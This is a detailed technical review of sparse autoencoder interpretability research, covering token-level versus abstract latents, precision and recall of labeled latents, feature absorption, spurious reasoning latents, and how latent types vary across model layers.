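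The temporal dictionary sets aside 20% of its latents as "high-level". A loss term rewards these latents for having similar activations on neighboring tokens of one text and different activations on tokens from other texts. The high-level latents are also trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the remaining 80% fill in what is missing. Simple classifiers trained on as few as one latent were much better at identifying the subject and the question when they used the temporal dictionary, and they lost little or nothing on part of speech.

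A classifier's accuracy reflects how easily information can be read from a few latents, not the share of latents that carry it. If a dictionary had one excellent latent for biology and 16,000 for punctuation, a classifier could still use the biology latent. The temporal dictionary was also no smoother overall than a standard one on Gemma 2 2B, where both scored 0.13 on the researchers' measure of how much activations change from token to token. Its high-level latents were smoother, at 0.10, and its other latents were rougher, at 0.15. All three designs the researchers tested on that model had an average autointerpretation score of 0.83, so these scores would not have revealed any difference in the kinds of latents.

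In the 2026 census, the temporal and BatchTopK dictionaries had almost exactly the same abstract share. This may be partly because only about 200 of the 1,000 sampled latents would have come from the temporal dictionary's high-level group. Still, if half of those had counted as abstract and the rest had matched the BatchTopK dictionary, the total would have been about 24%, well above the 16.8% observed. Wang and colleagues used a different model, a larger dictionary and a looser sparsity budget than Bhalla and colleagues, and they had an interest in beating this baseline. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that the temporal design greatly increases the abstract share, but it doesn't refute the gains on classification.

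### Why the training target may favor words

Wang et al. and Bhalla et al. attribute the prevalence of token-level latents to the training objective. An ordinary dictionary is trained to reconstruct the model's activation on each token separately, and the loss weights every part of that activation equally, whether it represents meaning, wording or formatting. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, so training favors those that reduce the error most.

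A simplified example shows how a dictionary could come to favor token-level latents. Suppose the activation on each token is the sum of three orthogonal parts, which represent the word (squared length 9), the topic (4) and the purpose of the passage (1). If only one latent can be active, a latent for the word leaves a squared error of 5, one for the topic leaves 10, and one for the purpose leaves 13, so a dictionary trained to minimize this error will learn words.

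Now suppose the dictionary has to rebuild the average activation over 100 tokens with the same topic and purpose. For simplicity, assume each token is a different word and the word directions are all at right angles to each other. The topic and purpose parts keep their squared lengths of 4 and 1, but the squared length of the word part falls from 9 to 9/100, or 0.09. A topic latent is now by far the best choice. The Mean-Chunk dictionary uses roughly this idea, although real words repeat and real directions overlap, so averaging removes less of the wording than in this example.

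The same numbers may explain why token-in-context latents are common. To represent both the word "the" and the topic of mathematics on one token, a dictionary could use two latents with activations of 3 and 2, for a total of 5 under the sparsity penalty. Or it could learn one latent whose direction combines them, which would give the same reconstruction with only one active latent, an activation of $\sqrt{9+4} \approx 3.6$ and so a lower penalty. But the dictionary would then need a separate latent for every combination of word and topic. If it had room for only one latent, a topic latent would be better, since it would help on all 100 tokens, while a latent for one word would help on only one. The incentive to learn word-specific latents is therefore strongest when a dictionary is wide but can use few latents at a time.

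Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether ordinary dictionaries miss information that lasts beyond one token. In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, they measured how much the model's activations kept pointing in a latent's direction after the latent fired. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in documents made by joining unrelated sentences. Past latent activations also helped reconstruct later model activations, but only when both came from the same natural document. These results support the claim that the model carries contextual information that a token-by-token dictionary doesn't represent as lasting.

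The missing information isn't necessarily abstract. A formatting signal may stay active for hundreds of tokens in a computer program, while an abstract event, such as the moment someone changes their mind, may take only a few. Duration and abstraction probably go together often enough for duration to be a useful clue, but we can't count abstract latents by counting long-lasting ones.

### Whether the words belong to the model

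Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that their dictionaries may be shallow because language models themselves may not represent much deep meaning. They consider this less likely than a failure of the method. A milder version of the objection is harder to dismiss. A model could represent a great deal of meaning while most of its distinct features still represent words in particular contexts.

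Language models have good reason to represent token-level information, because the current word is a large part of the evidence for predicting the next token. Bricken and colleagues point out that MLP layers are well suited to detecting combinations of tokens, so one might expect to find token-in-context latents there. These latents can also promote different next tokens for the same word, as the ones for "the" in machine learning and in algebra do, which is evidence that the model uses the distinction and that it is not an artifact of the dictionary. The evidence is weaker for pure single-token latents, which also appear in dictionaries for models with shuffled weights.

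Luo and colleagues provide some further support for the milder objection. In their design, every latent has a state that carries over from one token to the next:

$$h^{(t)} = \lambda\,h^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda)\,a^{(t)}$$

Here $a^{(t)}$ is the latent's activation on token $t$, and training sets a separate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each latent. The effect of an activation halves in about 7 tokens when $\lambda$ is 0.9 and in about 69 when it is 0.99. The researchers did not decide in advance which latents should last. Most ended up with short half-lives, and only a small tail had long ones, with similar distributions across starting weights and model sizes. The dictionary therefore learned mainly local latents, even though it could have learned many lasting ones. However, it still had to reconstruct each token's activation, so training put the same pressure on it to track wording.

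The strongest opposing evidence is that researchers can change the mix of token-level and abstract latents without changing the model. Wang and colleagues doubled the abstract share at the same layer by averaging over passages. When Bhalla and colleagues increased the high-level group from 20% to 50% of the latents, their classifiers became 9 points better at recognizing which question a token came from and 8 points worse at part of speech. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of the one just before it, had a similar effect. Such choices should not change the shares this much if the shares directly measured the model's features.

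Most token-level latents probably describe something real in the activations, but their share depends heavily on the training target. The 34.8% from passages is therefore not a corrected version of the 17.2%. An average over a passage contains less information about individual words than the activations on its tokens do, and a dictionary that describes the average well can't explain why the model put one particular word after another. Latents for "the" may be more useful for explaining that than latents for biology.

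A low abstract share can also understate how much abstract information a dictionary captures. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the current subject from the 1% of latents with the longest memory (about 160 of 16,384). It did nearly as well as a classifier that used latents selected with the subject labels.

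## Whether a latent covers the concept it is named after

If researchers label a latent "harmful requests", readers will assume that it fires only when a harmful request is present (specificity) and that it fires on all harmful requests (sensitivity). A latent needs both to match its label. Most published evidence about individual latents concerns specificity. When researchers have measured sensitivity, some latents with clear labels have scored poorly.

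### Two latents with the same label

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 passages contain a harmful request, and two latents both have the label "harmful requests".

| | Harmful request present | No harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A fires | 190 | 10 |
| Latent A is silent | 810 | 98,990 |
| Latent B fires | 950 | 9,050 |
| Latent B is silent | 50 | 89,950 |

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{fires, concept present}}{\text{all firings}} \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{fires, concept present}}{\text{all cases of the concept}}$$

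Latent A has a specificity of 190/200, or 95%, but a sensitivity of only 190/1,000, or 19%. Latent B has a specificity of 9.5% and a sensitivity of 95%. Neither is a good detector of harmful requests, because A misses most of them and B activates mostly on other inputs.

In most of statistics, these two quantities are called precision and recall, and "specificity" means the share of concept-free passages on which a detector does not activate. By that definition, latent B's specificity would be 91%, although its precision is only 9.5%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.32 for latent A and 0.17 for latent B. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports precision, recall and F1 for each latent on artificial data, where the researchers chose which features to include, but nobody has a list of the features present in a real language model.

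Someone who reads the texts that activate latent A will see 190 harmful requests and 10 mistakes, and will think it an excellent detector. They won't see the 810 harmful requests that failed to activate it. A detection test would miss most of these too, because if it drew 100 random passages from the 99,800 that don't activate latent A, only about one would contain a harmful request.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that sensitivity was harder for them to quantify than specificity. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. A latent may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it won't respond reliably to text chosen to match the label. They did test sensitivity on a very small scale by checking the Golden Gate Bridge latent on Wikipedia sentences in several languages.

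### Measuring sensitivity with generated texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a way to test thousands of latents without labels. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts that activate it, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with more weight on stronger activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, they also gave the model a written description of the latent, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it, they think because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

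Their most detailed results come from a dictionary of about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents, but only 2,061 passed both filters. A latent needed at least 15 activating texts in a sample of 2 million tokens, and it had to keep firing on at least 90% of those texts after the researchers cut each one to about 21 tokens.

Most of the 2,061 latents had high sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly with autointerpretation score (0.24). Of the 1,347 latents with an autointerpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. With only ten texts per latent, some of these low rates could be due to chance, but probably not most of them. A latent with a true firing rate of 90% would fire on five or fewer of its ten texts about once in 600 tries, which would produce about two cases among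 1,347 latents.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it. The raters did not know which kind of text they were judging. They found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83% for control texts that did activate the latent, and judged only one of the 62 unrelated. So the failures mostly come from the latents, though some of these latents may consistently follow a property that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed.

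Sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries. Across 29 dictionaries for the same layer, average scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of about 65,000 and from 0.85 to 0.87 at a width of about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven dictionary designs, and it remained after they controlled for how often latents fire. But the filters removed 51% of the latents in the narrower dictionaries and 79% in the widest ones, so the averages cover a smaller share of the latents in the widest dictionaries.

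These scores are probably higher than the latents would get if they were tested against their labels. The researchers excluded rare latents and those that need a long context, and they acknowledge that this may favor simpler latents. More importantly, they tested each latent on text similar to what it already fires on. Suppose a latent labeled "harmful requests" fires only on requests about weapons. GPT-4.1-mini would be given 15 requests about weapons and write ten more, so the latent could score 1.0 even though it ignores requests about poisons or fraud. The method can detect gaps within the range of a latent's own examples, but it can't detect a label that is too broad.

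### How a narrow latent can silence a general one

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified one cause of low sensitivity, which they call feature absorption. They studied the first letters of words, because every word has an unambiguous correct answer. Their main example concerns the letter S:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved cases, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete. They recorded the model's activation vector on the new word.
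2. They trained a linear probe for each letter. A probe is a simple classifier, which here learns the direction in activation space that best separates words with that first letter from other words.
3. They looked for the latent that best matched the probe for S. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3, latent 6510 clearly stood out. It had an F1 score of 0.81 at identifying words that start with S.
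4. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the latent missed. One was "short". Latent 6510 was silent on it, and latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.
5. They compared the two latents' directions. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, only about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 typically does on its own words, so it added about the same amount of "starts with S".
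6. They ablated the latents active on "short" and measured how much the model's preference for the letter S fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from it, the effect was no longer significant.

Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short", where a different latent provides that information. Someone who reads the texts that activate latent 6510 will see it activate only on words that start with S, and has no reason to suspect that "short" is missing.

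Chanin and colleagues trace this to the sparsity penalty. As with "the" in mathematical text, the penalty is lower for one latent that combines two directions than for two separate latents. The "short" latent can include the "starts with S" direction and rebuild the vector equally well on its own. The general latent must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include "starts with S" twice. This works only because "short" always starts with S, so the combined latent never adds that direction where it doesn't apply.

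The effect also appeared in a small artificial example with four features and four latents. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary learned one clean latent for each. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever that rarer feature was present. If this pattern were exact, the latent would have perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 20/25, or 80%.

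Absorption is more worrying than an ordinary error rate because the fifth that the latent misses is always the same case. A monitor that misses a random 20% of harmful requests will still catch most requests of every kind, but a monitor built on a general latent may miss every request about weapons if a narrower latent has absorbed them.

Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one general one. In a dictionary for layer 0, for example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Researchers can easily find both latents, and together they cover the letter. With absorption, the general latent remains and seems to cover the whole concept.

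To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They recorded an absorption if one other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest and its direction partly matched the probe's. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Sparser dictionaries also tended to have first-letter latents with high specificity and low sensitivity, while the reverse was true of dictionaries with a high L0. No dictionary's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

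Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the general latent still fires faintly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of the model's 26 layers, since by then the model has moved the letter information to another token. A larger limitation is that the measured rates are for spelling, although the argument about sparsity applies to any general concept with narrower cases. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses first letters to measure absorption, and nobody has a complete list of the passages that contain deception or sarcasm to measure it for those concepts.

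### Whether reasoning latents follow reasoning

Reasoning is a harder concept to check. Researchers often look for reasoning latents by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and ordinary text. Step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so this comparison would also pick out a latent for one of those words.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the latents that such comparisons select. They counted a latent as a genuine reasoning latent only if it fired reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, ignored ordinary text that merely contained phrases such as "therefore", and kept firing on paraphrased reasoning.

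They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using six open models. For each combination they ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the latent's average activation on each kind of text, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of activations within the two groups. They kept the top 100 latents, found the words and short phrases that most activated each one, inserted a few of these into non-reasoning text, and measured how much the latent's activation rose.

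Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents responded to the inserted words, including weak responses with a $d$ as low as 0.2. In the 14 combinations with Gemma 3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect, with a $d$ of at least 0.8. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each latent by its strongest result, which raises these percentages. Even so, a few words were enough to strongly activate a substantial share of the supposed reasoning latents.

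For the latents that did not respond, Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, searched for counterexamples. It guessed what each latent detected from the texts that activated it. Then it wrote non-reasoning text that fit the guess, and paraphrases of the reasoning passages that activated the latent most. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

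None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and the researchers classified 236 of them with high confidence as confounds. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

These results are strong evidence against labeling a latent "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text. They are weaker evidence that dictionaries contain no reasoning latent. Gemini was searching for failures, and a latent that tracked reasoning 90% of the time might still have had six counterexamples. Since no latent passed, it is also unclear whether a good but imperfect reasoning latent could have. The researchers selected candidates using only each latent's highest activation in a passage, which favors latents that spike on one word over those that are moderately active throughout an argument. They acknowledge that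 the model may spread information about reasoning across many latents.

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why sparse dictionaries might capture cue words more readily than the content of reasoning. Suppose the activation on a reasoning passage has two parts, each of length 1. The cue part lies in a single direction, while the content part is spread evenly over 100 directions, so its value in each is only 0.1. With a latent for every direction, the usual sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each activation and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8 and the content disappears. Real training is more complicated, and they present the theory only as motivation for their experiments. Unlike absorption, this effect doesn't require one concept to be a special case of another.

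### Removing the word "wait"

In a random sample, Wang and colleagues found twice as many abstract latents in a passage-trained dictionary as in an ordinary one. They also defined five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking, and tested how well single latents recognize each. For each kind, they had a language model write 500 passages, then used 400 to choose the best latent in each dictionary and 100 to test it. They set each latent's detection threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of a set of unrelated documents.

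They then had the model write two new versions of each test passage, one that kept the reasoning but removed cue words such as "wait", and one that kept the cue words but had no reasoning. On the backtracking passages without cue words, the latent from the passage-level Mean-Chunk dictionary had a recall of 66%, while the latents from the token-level BatchTopK and temporal dictionaries each had a recall below 5%. These two latents therefore fired on the passages about as often as the threshold allowed them to fire on unrelated text.

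With 100 test passages, the 95% interval for the 66% runs from about 56% to 75%, so the gap is far too large to be chance. But backtracking was an especially favorable case for the Mean-Chunk dictionary. Wang and colleagues also scored the dictionaries across all five kinds of reasoning, averaging a latent's recall on passages without cue words with the share of cue-only passages it correctly ignored. The BatchTopK dictionary scored 46.6% and the temporal dictionary 25.9%, while three dictionaries that combined two passage-level training targets scored between 59% and 64%. A latent that never fires would score 50%, since it would miss every case of reasoning and correctly ignore every cue, so the passage-level dictionaries beat that baseline by only 9 to 14 points.

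The test was also harder for the token-level dictionaries by design. Wang and colleagues found the words that most activated the BatchTopK and temporal latents, removed them from the passages that kept the reasoning, and added them to the passages that didn't. They did not do the same with words or phrases that might activate the Mean-Chunk latent. They defend this choice by arguing that people searching for reasoning will often need to find passages without the usual cues. That is a good reason to run the test, but a fair comparison would also remove and add the words or phrases that most activate the Mean-Chunk latent.

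How well a latent appears to match its concept also depends partly on how researchers turn its activations into a yes or no. When the researchers averaged the token-level activations over 128-token passages and reset the thresholds, the share of the original backtracking passages that the BatchTopK latent detected fell by 31 percentage points, while the share of cue-only passages it correctly rejected rose by 24 points.

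### The code-error latent

The latent for errors in code that Templeton and colleagues showcased in 2024 did better on this kind of test. They noticed it because it fired almost continuously in a short Python function after a variable misspelled as "rihgt". They considered several narrower explanations and wrote an example to test each one:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It detects errors in Python only | Similar bugs in C and Scheme | Fired |
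| It detects typos in general | Typos in English prose | Did not fire |
| It detects only typos in code | Division by zero and invalid input to functions | Fired |

The English typos tested specificity, and the other examples tested sensitivity, though only on a few cases. The researchers also tested how the latent affects the model. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. With one small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the code correctly, although the researchers note that this depended on the details of the prompt.

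This is good evidence that the latent represents something more general than a spelling pattern in one language. But Templeton and colleagues state that they have not established that it "exhaustively represents all forms of errors in code", and they suspect that many latents represent different kinds of errors. They tested it on a handful of examples, so its sensitivity could be 90% or 20%. They also don't describe testing correct code that contains words associated with errors. Several of the printed texts that activate the latent include such words, such as a function named "thisFunctionCrashes" and a module named "notAValidPythonModule". The misspelled variable and the division by zero show that the latent doesn't need these words, but the words alone might still activate it.

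The latent also comes from the smallest of the three Claude dictionaries. In a larger dictionary with a separate latent for division by zero, absorption could stop a general error latent from activating on those errors. To test this, researchers would need to collect a large set of programs with many kinds of known errors and count how many of each kind the latent misses.

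## How the mix of latents changes with layer

In several models, latents for single words are most common near the input, and in some they become common again near the output. The size of both trends depends heavily on the counting rule. This evidence only partly supports researchers' common expectation that a model's early layers represent words and grammar and its later layers represent meaning. If that expectation is right, the layer someone picks for a dictionary affects how abstract its latents look.

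### Evidence for the usual picture

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), latents specific to English follow the expected order. At layers 0 and 2 they mostly respond to punctuation, function words, parts of words and short common phrases. At layers 4 and 8 they respond to longer phrases and clauses, and at layer 15 to patterns such as list structure, formal or conversational style, and the flow of dialogue. These latents were selected, so the trend may not hold for whole dictionaries. However, the random samples that Heap and colleagues drew from trained Pythia models also support it, since latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens.

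Trends across layers that are based on latents' labels can be misleading, because nearly identical latents can get different labels. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents in neighboring layers of GPT-2 small by how closely their activations correlated over 10 million tokens. They found a latent related to panic at layer 0 and a near copy of it at every layer up to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 or more between neighboring layers. GPT-3.5 had labeled the layer 2 copy as instances of the word "panic" and the layer 3 copy as words related to feelings of fear or distress. Someone sorting latents by label would call the layer 2 copy token-level and the layer 3 copy abstract, although the correlation between them was 0.99.

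Balcells and colleagues also found latents that became more specialized with depth. A layer 2 latent fired on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer 4 latent still depended on the word but fired mainly on its use in court. The long list of latents for "the" that Bhalla and colleagues found by searching labels came from layer 12 of a 26-layer model, so word-specific latents exist well beyond the first layers.

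### Counting latents for single words

The largest count by layer is in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues. They analyzed 3.9 million latents from six models, ranging from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma 2 9B. For each latent they took the 20 tokens that activated it most and computed two numbers:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1-v_2}{v_1} \qquad\qquad \text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{20}$$

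Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, and $t_i$ is the token in slot $i$, ignoring capitalization and leading spaces. Purity is the share of the 20 slots that the most frequent word fills. In practice, the researchers also counted forms such as "follow" and "following" as the same word. A latent counts as single-token if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token is a complete word, meaning it begins with a space or equivalent marker.

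One latent at layer 0 of GPT-2 small has "follow" as its top token. Its purity is 1.00, because forms of "follow" fill every slot. Its gap is 0.40, so if its highest activation were 10, the next would be 6. This latent passes the rule. The rule would miss a latent that fired equally strongly on "follow" and "Follow", because its gap would be zero, although most people would say it detects one word.

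Cho and colleagues tried several thresholds on GPT-2 small:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete words only | Latents | Share of all 294,912 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% |

The researchers used the fourth row. The second row's looser thresholds give about 20 times as many latents, and an appendix uses even looser ones. The complete-word rule makes the biggest single difference, removing 91% of the latents that pass the other two tests. Many of those presumably fire on pieces of words, which makes them just as token-level as latents for whole words. The third row is therefore a better estimate of the token-level share than the fourth, though it still leaves out latents for punctuation or for small groups of words.

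The percentages in the last column differ from those in the paper, which gives 1.48% for the fourth row. Cho and colleagues state that they divide the count by 24,576, the width of one layer's dictionary. But their breakdown by layer shows that the 364 latents come from all twelve layers, which have 294,912 latents in total, so the share is 0.12%. By the paper's method the second row would be 29.2%, which could easily mislead a reader into thinking that nearly a third of GPT-2 small's latents detect one token.

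### The drop after layer 0

Of the 364 latents, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, layer 2 has 4, and no later layer has more than 3. Cho and colleagues suggest that layer 0 encodes which token is present before attention moves information between tokens. If so, the activation vector at layer 0 can depend only on the token and its position, and nearly every latent there must be token-level in the broad sense. Yet only 1.35% of that layer's latents pass the test. The drop from 331 to 17 is in the number of latents that cleanly detect one whole word. These are a small minority of token-level latents even in layer 0.

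About two-thirds of the single-token latents at layer 0 are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7% are for the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Latents for "the" in different contexts are a separate phenomenon.

The dictionary as a whole also changes sharply between layers 0 and 1. Cho and colleagues compared the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary with those of the next layer's, on a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same space. In GPT-2 small, the score was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 for later pairs. In Gemma 2 2B, the first score was 0.23 and the next four were only 0.34 to 0.42, so similarity did not jump in the same way after the first pair.

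Even in GPT-2 small, how stable the later layers look depends on the measure. Balcells and colleagues used the same dictionaries but counted two latents as the same only if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95. By that standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Two layers can span nearly the same directions but divide them among their latents differently.

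### Why single-word latents can return near the output

The concentration in layer 0 doesn't appear in the Gemma models. For these and for Llama 3.1 8B, Cho and colleagues used a second detector that needs no activating text. It compares a latent's direction with every token's embedding and selects the latent if one token matches much more closely than the rest, with a margin in the top 1% for that layer. Because it can select only about 1% of the latents in any layer, the detector is a poor measure of how common single-token latents are, but it is still useful for finding where they become scarce.

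| Dictionaries | Latents per layer | First layer | Highest count | Lowest count | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 16,384 | 82 | 157 (layer 2) | 51 (layer 19) | 101 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 16,384 | 76 | 157 (layer 4) | 42 (layers 25 and 26) | 141 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 32,768 | 280 | 328 (layer 1) | 1 (layer 31) | 1 |

In both Gemma models the count is high in the early layers, falls in the middle layers and rises again at the end. In Llama it falls almost to zero. Liu and Deng offer a likely reason in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to write them out, while Llama has two separate sets. A late latent that makes one output word more likely will therefore match that word's input embedding in Gemma but may not in Llama. The second detector used only input embeddings in Llama, so it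 could have missed these latents.

Liu and Deng measured the share of "semantic" latents, those tied to a group of similar tokens, separately on the input and output sides. In Llama, the output-side share started near zero and passed 50% at the last layer, while the input-side share was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. In Gemma, both shares were high at both ends of the model and lower in the middle.

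The levels of these curves mean little, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one chosen layer. The shapes are more trustworthy, because they changed little when the output-side cutoffs were moved anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles. When Liu and Deng ablated 100 of these latents per layer, the score of the associated token changed more than it did for a matched control in 88% to 100% of cases.

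This is a problem for the simple version of the expectation. A language model ends by predicting a token, so its last layers are likely to represent particular words, and abstract latents may be most common somewhere between the first and last layers. But a latent that isn't tied to any group of tokens need not be abstract. Liu and Deng also found that middle-layer latents are the most involved in the next layer's attention, so some of them may mainly affect which positions the model attends to.

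### Model size and dictionary family

Cho and colleagues report that single-token latents become rarer in larger models, from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. These figures may not be comparable. If the 0.47%, like the 1.48%, were a count over all layers divided by one layer's width, it couldn't be lower than the 0.50% the paper gives for layer 0 alone. At least one of these numbers must have been calculated with a different denominator or detector. If the Gemma figures are shares of all latents, the matching figure for GPT-2 small is 0.12%, and the share doesn't decline steadily with model size. The researchers caution that three models are too few to establish the form of a trend.

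The paper's comparison of dictionary families is fragile for a related reason. Llama Scope is an open set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, and by the first detector its single-token latents are 46 times rarer than those in Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B. The paper attributes their near absence to Llama Scope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU, which altered the activations. Llama Scope's reported gap ratios reach only 0.17, well below the required 0.3. By the second detector, the difference is about twofold, with 2,872 single-token latents out of 1,048,576 (0.27%) in Llama Scope and 3,759 out of 688,128 (0.55%) in Gemma Scope. The second detector understates real differences because of its 1% ceiling, but the 46-fold gap probably reflects the first detector more than how the two dictionaries represent words.

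### What happens when researchers delete them

To test whether the models depend on these single-token latents, Cho and colleagues ablated them one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the latent's token. As controls, they ablated other latents that fired about as strongly. They did this at every available layer for seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating a single-token latent lowered its token's score significantly more than ablating a control.

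In Gemma 2 2B, deleting latents in later layers had a larger direct effect on the output. With Gemma Scope, the token's score dropped by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. With BatchTopK dictionaries, the average drops were 0.006 and 0.182. Early deletions had little direct effect on the output but disrupted the layers that followed much more.

Llama 3.1 8B shows the opposite pattern for direct effects. The drop averages about 0.76 over its first eight layers and 0.32 over its last eight, and is by far the largest at layer 1. Part of the layer 1 drop may come from deleting something that points toward the token's embedding, since the control latents with the most similar directions lowered the score by 1.3 there, compared with 1.9 for the single-token latents. So the paper's summary, that depth determines whether the damage spreads or affects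 the output directly, fits Gemma better than Llama.

The families also differed in how replaceable a latent was. Cho and colleagues ranked all tokens by how strongly a layer's activation vector pointed toward them, and checked whether the latent's token stayed within twice its original rank after they deleted the latent. It did for 96% to 98% of latents in Llama Scope and 62% to 71% in Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. They conclude that Llama Scope's latents are redundant, meaning that other latents carry the same information. But their tables list Llama Scope only for Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, and the other two families only for Gemma and GPT-2 models, so the difference could come from the models.

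Comparisons within one model are more convincing. Across 627 pairs of latents, each pair matched on token and Gemma model, BatchTopK latents had a larger effect than Gemma Scope latents. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, deleting the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the token's score by 2.72 in the BatchTopK dictionary and 0.38 in the Gemma Scope dictionary. Someone who found only the Gemma Scope latent might conclude that the model barely relies on it.

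### A dictionary that chooses its own layer

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, found a pattern that looks like the reverse of the usual expectation. They trained one dictionary on activations from several layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model. For each token $t$, they calculated attribution at every layer $l$ from 3 to 11, as Templeton and colleagues did for single latents, but for the whole activation vector $\mathbf{h}_l$:

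$$s_l^{(t)} = \nabla_{\mathbf{h}_l}\log p(\text{next token})\cdot \mathbf{h}_l$$

After putting the scores on a common scale, they kept only the vector from the highest-scoring layer.

They then had GPT-4o sort 100 latents into four kinds and recorded which layers each latent's most activating tokens came from. The last row of the table below adds up their figures for all tokens.

| Kind of latent | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
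|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| A concept across different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| A contextual or discourse pattern | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Token-level, syntactic or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| All tokens | 36.6% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

Token-level and syntactic latents drew most often on the deepest layers (40.1%), and latents for concepts drew mostly on the shallowest. The first result is weak because 37.3% of all tokens came from the deepest layers. Zeng and colleagues also found that 87% of the latents drew on a single layer, so the effective sample size is the number of latents. In a check on 100 latents, GPT-4o classified 23 as token-level or syntactic. With 23 latents, a 95% interval around 40% would run from about 23% to 60%.

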